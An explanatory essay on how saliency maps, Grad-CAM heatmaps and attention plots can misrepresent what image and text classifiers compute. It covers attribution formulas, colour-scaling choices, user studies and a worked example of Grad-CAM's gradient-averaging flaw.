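# How saliency maps, attention plots and Grad-CAM heatmaps can mislead their readers

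## What a heatmap explanation is and what readers infer from it

A heatmap explanation is a coloured overlay on an image or a text that marks the parts a scoring method rates as important to one output of a machine-learning model. People use them mostly with neural networks, whose millions of internal numbers nobody can interpret directly. The best-known types are saliency maps, Grad-CAM heatmaps and attention plots.

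Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) describe a typical case in *Grad-CAM*. They gave a trained image classifier a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, then computed a heatmap for the category "tiger cat". A red patch covered the cat but not the dog. In the heatmap for "boxer", the patch covered the dog instead. Anyone who sees the first heatmap is likely to conclude that the network recognised the cat much as a person would, by its face and striped coat. The caption to the paper's diagram of the method encourages this conclusion by describing the heatmap as "where the model has to look to make the particular decision". But Selvaraju and colleagues concede that such a coarse patch leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. The meaning of the colours determines how much of the reader's conclusion the heatmap supports.

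### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image as a grid of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue) and returns a number, called the class score, for each category it covers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs to cover 1,000 categories, so it produced 1,000 scores for every picture. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the correct category tends to get the highest score, so nobody writes rules for individual categories such as cats.

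A final step usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan and colleagues used the scores from before that step, because a class's probability can rise when other classes' scores fall, even if there is no new evidence for that class. Grad-CAM also uses the unconverted scores.

A gradient measures how fast the class score changes when another number changes slightly. If brightening a single pixel by a tiny amount raises the cat score by three times that amount, the gradient for that pixel is 3. The gradient is zero if the score doesn't change and negative if it falls. One backward pass through the network, the same procedure used in training, computes the gradients for all pixels at once. They describe the effect of small changes to this one photograph and can be quite different for another.

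Most of the classifiers in the early heatmap literature contain convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches the filter. Each filter produces its own grid of recorded values, called a feature map. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so their values can respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. The feature maps also get smaller in later layers. In VGG-16, one of the networks in the cat-and-dog example, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14, so 196 cells cover the whole photograph.

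### Three kinds of heatmap, and why people make them

Heatmap methods normally explain a classifier that has already been trained for accuracy, with its weights fixed. A separate procedure, called feature attribution, scores each part of an input by its importance to a particular output.

An input-level saliency map scores every pixel. In the original version by Simonyan and colleagues, the score is the size of the gradient, and the map tends to look like a scatter of bright dots. A Grad-CAM map takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient, adds them up and enlarges the small result to cover the photograph, so it looks like a soft blob. Attention plots show the attention layers found in many language models and newer image models. These layers mix information from some positions into others, and the plot shades each word or image patch by its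 share in the mix. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces a standard example: a model is given the statement that Sandra travelled to the garden and the question "Where is Sandra?", and its largest attention weight is on "garden". A reader can easily conclude that the shaded word determined the answer.

Vision researchers also use "saliency map" for a map of where people look first, but none of these heatmaps records human eye movements. Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for a network that answers questions about pictures. For 1,374 question-and-image pairs, they compared these with maps of where people had looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would give zero. They count this as a success for a network that was not trained to locate things, but the correlation is far too low for one kind of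 map to stand in for the other.

One argument for gradient-based heatmaps is that they take little computation. A gradient saliency map needs a single backward pass and no annotation beyond the category labels already used in training. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. That is typically a tenth or less of the computation required by an older technique, found in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which covers patches of the image one after another and reruns the classifier each time. Neither gradient saliency nor Grad-CAM requires retraining or a change to the network's design, so both work on a model already in service. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which needs only the model's outputs. It fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of one input, which took about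 ten minutes per image for a large network of the time.

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted explanations to expose failures in models that are still much weaker than people. For models about as good as people, they wanted explanations to help users place appropriate trust, which includes withholding it. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the first purpose. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". On a separately gathered set of websites about religion, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many such words scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) and higher on the websites (69.0%), so anyone who relied on held-out accuracy would have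 picked the worse model.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision matters, engineers should build a model whose workings a person can follow rather than explain a black box afterwards. She says that doing so often doesn't reduce accuracy. Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful variables such as age and number of past crimes. She grants that deep networks brought major gains for images, but holds that designers can build some interpretability into those models too. Ribeiro and colleagues disagree about the loss of accuracy, and they value a method that works on any model because it lets people compare models of different types.

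### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse these two separate qualities. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a faithful image map should mark all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

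Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that is plausible but not faithful. A program colours parts of a text to explain a classifier's output. It colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users find the coloured content words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. The colours help users even though they are designed to reflect nothing the classifier did. The example is extreme, because the program would need a way to detect the classifier's errors, but any correlation between plausible-looking maps and correct outputs would have some of the same effect.

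An explanation can also seem absurd and still describe the model accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. For a husky misclassified as a wolf, LIME correctly highlighted the snow. The explanations were also useful to readers. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing them and 3 did afterwards.

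An odd-looking map may therefore result from a poor explanation or a poor model, and readers cannot tell which by studying the map. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility. People who could judge whether a map was faithful to the model would already understand the model and would not need the map.

Engineers can train a classifier to produce more plausible heatmaps without making it much more accurate. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually appeared with one type of garment. They then trained classifiers with a penalty for maps that placed importance outside the garment. The share of importance that fell on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, while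 average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training pictures, for instance by showing the garment without its background, worked better when the cue could be separated from the garment, with average gains of up to 4.8 points.

Rudin points out that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself, so readers shouldn't expect perfect faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input.

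### The argument behind the picture

Someone who looks at the red patch on the cat and comes away trusting the classifier has relied on four premises, usually without stating them:

1. The picture shows the scores.
2. The scores show what this trained model used.
3. What the model used is why it decided as it did.
4. A reader who sees this can judge whether to trust the model.

"Used" has a modest meaning here: the model's output depends on that part of the input. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence.

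One can check whether the picture shows the scores by comparing it with the numbers behind it. It does if viewers can tell from the colours which parts scored high and roughly by how much, and if a different colour scale or more smoothing would not change their impression. The colours themselves have no fixed meaning. In the cat-and-dog figure, red marks a high score in some of the Grad-CAM panels, while blue marks the evidence in the panels made by covering up patches. Resolution also limits the detail a heatmap can show. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of one set of heatmaps stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to separate one finger from the next, however closely the colour seems to follow the hand.

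Testing whether the scores show what the model used requires experiments on the model. A common one is the deletion test, which *AnswerMap* (2026) describes for a model that answers questions about images. The tester removes the region that the map marks, asks the question again, and compares the result with that of removing a random region of the same size. The sign-language study included a version of this test on 200 images. When pixels were deleted in order of their Grad-CAM scores, the probability of the predicted sign fell about 2.6 times as fast as under random deletion. This is solid support for the scores on this model and these images, although, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, such results vary with the size of the deleted pieces and with what replaces them.

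Other evidence goes against the premise that attribution scores show what a model has learned to use. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs. They stamped a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats for one group of models, on half of each for a second group, and on none for a third. The first group learned to use the mark, since its performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when the mark no longer went with dogs. On that premise, the watermark should have stood out far more for this group than for the others, but it stood out for every group with all five methods tested, which did not include Grad-CAM. The presence of the mark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance fell on that area, while its link with a category during training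 explained at most 3%. Some of the highlighting may be justified, because models trained without the watermark did slightly worse on images that carried it, but the near-absence of any difference between the groups is much harder to defend.

Even if a heatmap marks what the model used, it may not explain why the model decided as it did. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with nearly identical heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so the maps don't show how the network tells a husky from a flute. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a "tiger cat" map can correctly highlight the cat when the classifier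 has decided that the picture shows an aeroplane.

Supporting this third premise requires changing only the property the reader has in mind, such as the stripes, and finding that the decision changes as predicted. It would also help to know which question the map is supposed to answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and find no consensus on what saliency maps are for. Fur texture may explain why the network chose husky over shih-tzu but have little to do with why it classified the animal as a dog.

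Only studies of people can show whether heatmaps help readers judge whether to trust a model. These studies need to test whether people who see heatmaps accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones more often than people who see only the outputs. If heatmaps lead people to accept more outputs whether or not they are correct, the result is overreliance, which means accepting wrong outputs. The studies also need to respect Ribeiro and colleagues' distinction between trusting one prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it, because a handful of sensible maps bears mostly on the first kind of trust. Even if heatmaps do help users, that doesn't make the earlier premises true, as the example of the coloured punctuation marks shows.

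Overinterpretation means accepting a later premise on evidence for an earlier one. The deletion test on sign-language images is evidence that the output depended on the marked region. It did not examine why the model decided as it did, so a reader who concludes from it that the network reads finger positions as a signer does is overinterpreting. The viewer of the red patch on the cat skips more steps, going directly from a picture of some scores to trust. The network may well respond to faces and striped coats, but the picture alone is not enough evidence that it does. In the husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues had evidence beyond the heatmap, because they had chosen the training photographs themselves and had checked on 60 others that the answer followed the snow.

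## How attribution scores become a picture

A heatmap shows scores that a program has already computed. People choose the formula for the scores and how to turn them into colours, often by accepting a software package's defaults. Even when every score is correct, the heatmap can misrepresent them, and then the first premise, that the picture shows the scores, is false.

### What the numbers measure

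Apart from Grad-CAM, six formulas account for many of the heatmaps in use. In all of them, S is the class score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, or the value of some other part of the input. The plain gradient is

∂S/∂xᵢ

The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and can be a poor guide to large ones, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad*. If the score has levelled off, which is called saturation, a pixel may have a strong overall effect but a gradient close to zero.

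Gradient times input multiplies that number by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the product of a pixel's value and its gradient is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. In a deep network, it is what the pixel would add if the network behaved like a linear model near the input photograph, as Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) explains. The product is always zero for a pixel whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If the program codes black as 0, the map can never highlight the ball.

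Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. This method needs a baseline image b, often a black one. It adds up the gradients along a straight path of blended images from the baseline to the photograph:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ evaluated at b + α(x − b), dα

Integrated Gradients is complete, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines the term. The scores of all the pixels add up to the model's output for this image minus its output for the baseline, so each pixel's score is its share of that difference.

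SHAP is also complete but divides the difference by another rule. The program imagines revealing the parts of the image one at a time and notes how much the expected output changes when part i appears. The score is the average of that change over every possible order:

average over all orders of [v(parts before i, and i) − v(parts before i)]

Here v is the expected output when the revealed parts keep their values and the rest are filled in from a baseline, which for SHAP is usually the distribution of the training data. An image cut into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ possible sets of revealed patches, so software estimates the average from a sample of these sets.

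Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network. Each unit k divides the relevance Rₖ it has received among the units j that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, meaning its activation aⱼ times the connecting weight wⱼₖ:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / sum of all contributions to k) × Rₖ

Each pixel's score is the share that reaches it. The rule has several variants. The original is equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor, according to *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019).

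Occlusion covers patch i and runs the classifier again:

S(x) − S(x with patch i covered)

An occlusion score is the simplest attribution score to interpret, because it is the measured effect of covering one patch of the image. It also depends on what covers the patch.

A classifier that takes a single pixel as input can show how the methods differ. Its score rises from 0 by 1 for every tenth of full brightness until the pixel is half bright, then stays at 5. In this example, the pixel is white.

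| Method | Score of the white pixel |
| --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, white baseline | 0 |
| SHAP, training pixels half black and half white | 2.5 |
| LRP | 5, or 0 if constants inside the network take a share |
| Occlusion with black | 5 |
| Occlusion with mid-grey | 0 |

Every entry is correct. Darkening the pixel slightly does not change the model's score, and turning it black lowers the score by 5 points. Someone who sees only a bright or dark spot on a heatmap cannot tell which of these effects it represents.

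### Why methods disagree about one photograph

The same thing happens with real networks. Smilkov and colleagues inspected maps for a random sample of 200 images and found that their own method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gave more coherent pictures than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave the sharpest pictures but tended to fail on images with uniform backgrounds, where averaging helped most. They had no correct map to compare with, so they checked whether the highlights fell on the object and whether maps for two objects in one photograph differed. The first check tests whether a map is plausible, but it can't settle which of two disagreeing maps is faithful to the network.

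Changing the baseline can change the map that a single method produces. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this on the VGG-16 network for Integrated Gradients and for Deep Taylor Decomposition, a relative of LRP. Each method gave diverging maps for two different baselines. The paper also considers adding a constant to every pixel value and adjusting the biases in the network's first layer to compensate. The weights, gradients and predictions stay the same, but gradient times input changes because the pixel values have changed. Whether a black object can light up in the map therefore depends on a coding convention that has no effect on any prediction.

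Maps also differ because they explain different outputs. Simonyan and colleagues explained the class score before its conversion to a probability. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) instead explained the probability of "fireboat", arguing that it depends on the scores of all the classes and so reflects why the network chose this label over the others. Elisha and colleagues show three different maps for one photograph of a sports car, depending on whether the question is why "sports car", why "sports car" rather than "convertible", or why "sports car" rather than a whole group of classes.

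Some of the apparent disagreement between attribution methods comes from how researchers compare them. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, 2022) points out that researchers apply different methods at different layers of the network, which skews the result, and instead evaluates all methods at the same layers. A soft blob from a late layer and a scatter of dots from the input would look different even if the methods otherwise agreed.

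Two maps can therefore conflict without either being wrong. But readers normally get only one map, with no sign that another reasonable method or baseline would have highlighted different parts of the input.

### From scores to colours

A colour photograph gets three attribution scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a heatmap shows only one. According to *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019), programmers typically reduce the three to their sum or to a norm, which measures their overall size. If a pixel scores +3 in red, −3 in blue and 0 in green, the sum is 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant. Adding the absolute values instead gives 6, and the pixel may be among the brightest in the picture. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations* uses a recipe from the SmoothGrad software that adds the absolute values, caps the largest results and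 rescales everything to lie between 0 and 1.

Taking absolute values removes the sign of each score. Smilkov and colleagues defend this for plain gradients on everyday photographs, where the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. For handwritten digits, which are always white in their data, they regard a positive gradient as a positive signal for the class. Their defence is weaker for a complete method, where a negative score is a share of the output that counts against the class. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues found that many negative scores sit beside positive ones along the same edge and add only clutter, but that occasionally a whole feature counts against the predicted class. They suggest showing experts both signs first and hiding the negatives only if they prove redundant.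 They also warn that unsigned maps from two very different networks can look alike, which matters for the randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where each map appears in a signed and an unsigned version. *REVEX* (2024) describes another practice, used in explanations of video, of drawing only the positive scores, which leaves out all evidence against the class.

Clipping sets every score above some limit to that limit. Without it, a handful of extreme pixels take up the whole colour range and the map may come out almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of them do not exceed. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues first drew the positive scores for the fireboat photograph without clipping, on a linear scale from 0 to 255. The picture looked much like one of the top 500 pixels alone, which held only 7.7%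 of the total. Water jets on the left of the boat lit up, while similar jets on the right stayed dark, as did the boat itself. To see 75% of the total, a viewer would have needed to make out pixels with about one twenty-fifth of the top score. The linear scale gave these a brightness of about 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile made them visible by raising their brightness to about 50, but it also removed the differences among the top 1% of pixels.

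Rescaling normally divides each score by the largest score in the same map, or by the map's 99th percentile. The strongest pixel in every map then gets the strongest colour, however small its score. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) includes a figure that shows one explanation scaled by four different divisors, and recommends a common divisor for a whole set of maps.

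Taking absolute values and then rescaling can make very different attribution scores look identical. For example, an attribution method might give the four patches of image A the scores +6, −6, +2 and −2, and those of image B the scores 0.06, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02. Absolute values turn A's scores into 6, 6, 2 and 2. Dividing each image's scores by its largest then gives 1, 1, 0.33 and 0.33 for both, so both heatmaps have the same two bright patches and two dim ones. But A's scores add up to zero because strong evidence for the class is cancelled by equally strong evidence against it. If the method is complete, the model's output for A is therefore no higher than for the baseline. B's scores add up to 0.16, which is weak support with nothing against it. A reader of either heatmap would probably conclude, wrongly, that two patches strongly supported the class. Within each image, though, a brighter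 patch does have a score of larger magnitude.

Many programs also smooth the finished map, for example by blurring it. For brain scans, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes a pipeline that takes absolute values, blurs them with a filter 4 millimetres wide, divides by the 99th percentile and hides everything below a threshold. The thresholds ranged from none to the 99th percentile, which leaves 1% of the map visible. Blurring spreads importance into neighbouring tissue whose scores may have been low. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues use image-processing operations that fill small holes and delete small isolated spots. They acknowledge that a network may rely on a texture that looks like noise, in which case tidying makes the picture less faithful.

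SmoothGrad smooths at an earlier stage. It adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and draws the average:

(1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the gradient map and n is the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues used 50 copies and found that noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range worked well. They average because gradients can be erratic. As they moved from one image to another that looked identical to a person, the gradients for a single pixel swung sharply, even though the classifier stayed correct throughout. They infer that a local average is more meaningful than the value at one point, but allow that the scattered dots in an unsmoothed map may accurately describe the network.

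The variation in a pixel's score from map to map is a form of uncertainty, and the averaged picture hides it. A pixel can have the same mean score whether its scores are nearly identical across fifty maps or vary widely. The program has already computed the values needed to draw a second map showing this spread, as it has when it estimates SHAP values from random samples, but the usual plotting procedure doesn't include that map.

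Enlargement affects maps from late layers most. When a program stretches VGG-16's 196 cells over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it fills in the values between cells by interpolation to produce 50,176 coloured points. The interpolation creates the patch's smooth outline, which may seem to follow the animal's body.

Finally, the program assigns colours to the scores and overlays them on the photograph. Ideally a feature with twice the score would look twice as bright, but Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues note that perceived brightness is not proportional to physical brightness, so no simple scale achieves this exactly. *REVEX* describes the usual overlay as a blend in which a transparency setting controls how much of the photograph shows through. A colour photograph's hues mix with those of the map. Converting the photograph to greyscale avoids this but removes details that the viewer may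 need.

The Unofficial Google Data Science blog uses the scores as a soft mask, which leaves the photograph visible where they are high and darkens it elsewhere. The result looks precise because the viewer sees real fur or water, but that fine detail comes from the photograph, not the scores. Multiplying gradients by the input has a similar effect. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even if the gradients contain no edge.

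### How design changes what viewers conclude

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) tested whether such choices affect viewers when the scores stay the same. They computed Grad-CAM maps for photographs and drew them as masks showing only the regions above a threshold, as contour lines, and as continuous heatmaps. Ninety people took part, 30 for each style, and each completed 60 trials. In each trial, participants saw nine versions of one map with different thresholds or colour ranges, and picked all the versions they thought captured the object. The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because they expected design to matter little when the fit was obviously good or bad.

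Zhao and colleagues measured how well a map fit an object by dividing the area they shared by the area they covered together. When the fit was poor, heatmaps, contours and masks did about equally badly. As it improved, approval rose nearly twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. The researchers estimated that an increase of 0.25 in fit added about two approved versions out of nine for heatmaps and about one for masks. For one polar bear image, a participant approved six heatmap versions and another approved three masks of the same scores. The heatmap viewer seems to have ignored the fainter colours around the bear, which a mask shows as boldly as everything else.

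Participants also approved more maps that spilled over the object (3.6 versions on average) than maps that covered too little of it (2.4). For heatmaps, the most important setting was the score at which colour begins, so a designer can make the same scores look like a good or a bad match by moving one slider. Zhao and colleagues built a tool that predicts viewers' approval at each setting, and they leave the choice to the designer. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues warn that optimising the picture for agreement with people encourages confirmation bias, and a designer who simply picked the most approved setting would be doing this. Participants judged only the match between map and object, so the study does not show whether they understood the classifier.

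Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues had five ophthalmologists grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and then compare two drawings of the same attribution scores. On 87 images, the doctors preferred the unclipped map to one clipped at the 30th and 95th percentiles by about two to one. The unclipped maps more often missed important features, while the clipped ones more often highlighted features the doctors considered irrelevant. On another 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines around the main regions to the clipped map, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed more features.

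The experiment recorded doctors' preferences and did not measure whether diagnoses improved. A highlight that a doctor considers irrelevant may be the most useful one on the map, and a map tuned to doctors' preferences might leave it out. For example, one clipped map marked a notch in the retinal photograph that is not a sign of disease. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate certain cameras with certain diagnoses.

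Colour scales have had less effect on performance. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked 455 online participants to judge from 16 heatmaps whether a classifier's predictions were correct. Each person saw maps from one method in three colour scales. Accuracy averaged 51.4%, close to guessing, while mean confidence was 73%. Labarta and colleagues report no significant differences in accuracy between the colour scales, but their published tests compare participants with and without visual impairments within each scale, rather than comparing the scales with each other. Accuracy this close to guessing also leaves little room for a poor colour scale to reduce it.

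The clearest result is that the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, felt less confident and found the task more effortful than the other participants did. The gap in confidence was wider with Cividis, a colour scale designed for people with colour-vision deficiency, than with an ordinary blue-white-red scale (effect sizes of 0.46 and 0.30).

Attribution scores for text can also mislead readers when they are shown as colours. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues set text aside because a program can print one number per word. But many explanations colour the words instead, and a long word then gets a larger coloured area than a short word with the same score. In the experiments of *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), word length affected how important readers thought a word was. Readers also judged colours against each other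 instead of against the fixed ends of the scale, so a moderate score can look high among low ones. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) used different texts and a different attribution method, and reproduced the effects of word length, capital letters and a sentence's position in the series. The effects appeared even when the scores were random. A bar chart with marked ends at 0 and 1 gives every word the same space, but it separates the scores from the text.

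### What signed colours and printed totals repair

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that most of these losses come from how the map is drawn, and can be fixed by giving positive and negative scores different colours and printing the total. This works for the four patches. Image A now has two red and two blue patches and a total of 0, while image B is all red with a total of 0.16. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues recommend something similar, a label showing the class, its prediction score and what the colours mean.

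Even with signs and totals, readers can't always tell how large the scores are. Suppose image C has the scores +0.06, −0.06, +0.02 and −0.02. Its total is 0, the same as A's, and if each map is still scaled to its own maximum, the two maps look identical. Readers need the number at the top of the colour scale (6 for A and 0.06 for C), or one scale for all the maps they are meant to compare. On a common scale, maps with weak scores come out almost blank, which is accurate, but readers then can't see which of the weak scores was largest.

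The sum of a map's attribution scores has a clear meaning only for complete methods. The sum of plain gradients, for example, does not equal any difference between two outputs. Even with Integrated Gradients, the sum is relative to the baseline, so a reader can't interpret it without knowing whether the baseline was black or white. A red patch also doesn't guarantee that strengthening the feature would raise the output, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove for complete methods that also satisfy a condition called linearity.

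The label could name the method, the baseline and the output explained, and a second map could show how much the scores vary across noisy copies of the input. An expert could then reconstruct roughly what the scores were and how stable they were. This information would not resolve a disagreement between two properly labelled maps, because readers would still have to decide which question matters for their purpose. There is also little evidence that ordinary readers would use it. Two-thirds of the participants in the study by Labarta and colleagues had a bachelor's degree and most reported some experience with explainable AI, yet they barely did better than chance.

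## Whether Grad-CAM marks the places the model used

Signs, totals and labels help a heatmap represent its scores accurately, but the scores can still misrepresent the model. The second premise is that the scores show what this trained model used. For Grad-CAM, that is mainly a claim about location, because a soft patch over a cat marks only a general area. The premise holds if the class score depended more on the highlighted area than on the dark areas.

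### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised for one type of convolutional network. A network of this type reduces each of its last feature maps to a single number by summing or averaging the cells, a step known as global average pooling. The class score is then a weighted sum of those numbers:

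S = Σₖ wₖ × (Aₖ summed over all cells)

Here Aₖ is feature map k, and wₖ is the weight that training gave it for this class. Adding in a different order gives the same total. One can combine the feature maps at each cell first and then add up the cells:

S = Σ over cells of [Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(cell)]

The expression in brackets is the cell's CAM value. These values add up to the class score, so each one is its cell's exact contribution. If a cell's value is 3 and the class score is 12, that cell supplied a quarter of the score. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

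CAM works only on networks that end with pooling and a single layer of weights. VGG-16 instead passes its last feature maps through three fully connected layers, in which each unit has a separate weight for every number it receives. To use CAM on VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues had to replace these layers and retrain the network. Its top prediction was then wrong for 33.4% of photographs, up from 31.2%.

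Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps for networks as they stood. A network like VGG-16 has no single weight for each feature map, so Grad-CAM uses the average gradient instead:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ over cells of ∂S/∂Aₖ(cell)

Z is the number of cells. The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

Grad-CAM(cell) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(cell))

Grad-CAM sets the negative values in its grid to zero because those areas probably belong to other categories in the picture. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and rescales its values.

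In a network with global average pooling, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, which is proportional to wₖ. Averaging the gradients therefore loses no information, and after rescaling, the Grad-CAM map is the same as the positive part of the CAM map. In other networks, the gradients within a feature map can differ, but Grad-CAM still applies their average to every cell.

### From grid cells to pixels

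Each cell of VGG-16's grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, and interpolation fills in the colours between cells. If one cell has the value 1 and its right-hand neighbour 0, the colour fades evenly over the 16 pixels between their centres, wherever the edge of the animal is. A reader therefore can't tell from the outline of the patch whether the network used the tip of an ear or the wall behind it.

Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that thin objects such as bicycles could be missing from the map, and suspected that the coarse grid was the cause. Some other classifiers have an even coarser grid. GoogLeNet's last feature maps measure 7 by 7, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. When Zhou and colleagues removed some of its later layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, the error rate in locating objects with CAM fell from 60.1% to 56.4%.

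A cell's value also depends on pixels outside its own block. The area of the image that can affect a value is called its receptive field. After one layer of 3-by-3 filters, each value has a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels. The next layer combines neighbouring values, which widens the receptive field to 5 by 5, and every layer that shrinks the grid speeds up the growth. In VGG-16, a cell in the last feature maps has a receptive field of 196 by 196 pixels, about 150 times the area of the block beneath it. A cell over a dog's head could therefore be bright because of a collar or a sofa cushion well outside the block.

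Zhou and colleagues justify simply enlarging the map to the size of the image by expecting each filter to respond to some visual pattern within its receptive field. This is reasonable, since convolutional layers keep the general layout of the image and pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge. The highlighted patch is therefore a fair guide to the neighbourhood that mattered, but the pixels directly under the brightest colour may not have mattered most.

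### How averaging can highlight a cell that lowered the score

Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can cause errors even before it enlarges the heatmap. Suppose a network's last convolutional layer produces one feature map with four cells, followed by a single linear layer with weights −1, 3, 1 and 1. The gradients equal those weights, so their average is (−1 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.

| Cell | Feature map | Gradient | Grad-CAM value | Actual contribution |
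| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The class score is −4 + 6 = 2. The Grad-CAM heatmap is hottest at the first cell, although that cell lowered the score. Setting that cell to zero would raise the score from 2 to 6.

This can happen because the linear layer has a separate weight for each position. For example, if the filter responds to blue, a network might learn to count blue at the bottom of a photograph towards "boat" and blue at the top against it. Grad-CAM averages these weights into one, which cannot represent both effects. With pooling, all four weights would be equal, so Grad-CAM would give the actual contributions.

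Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose multiplying each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

HiResCAM(cell) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(cell) × Aₖ(cell)

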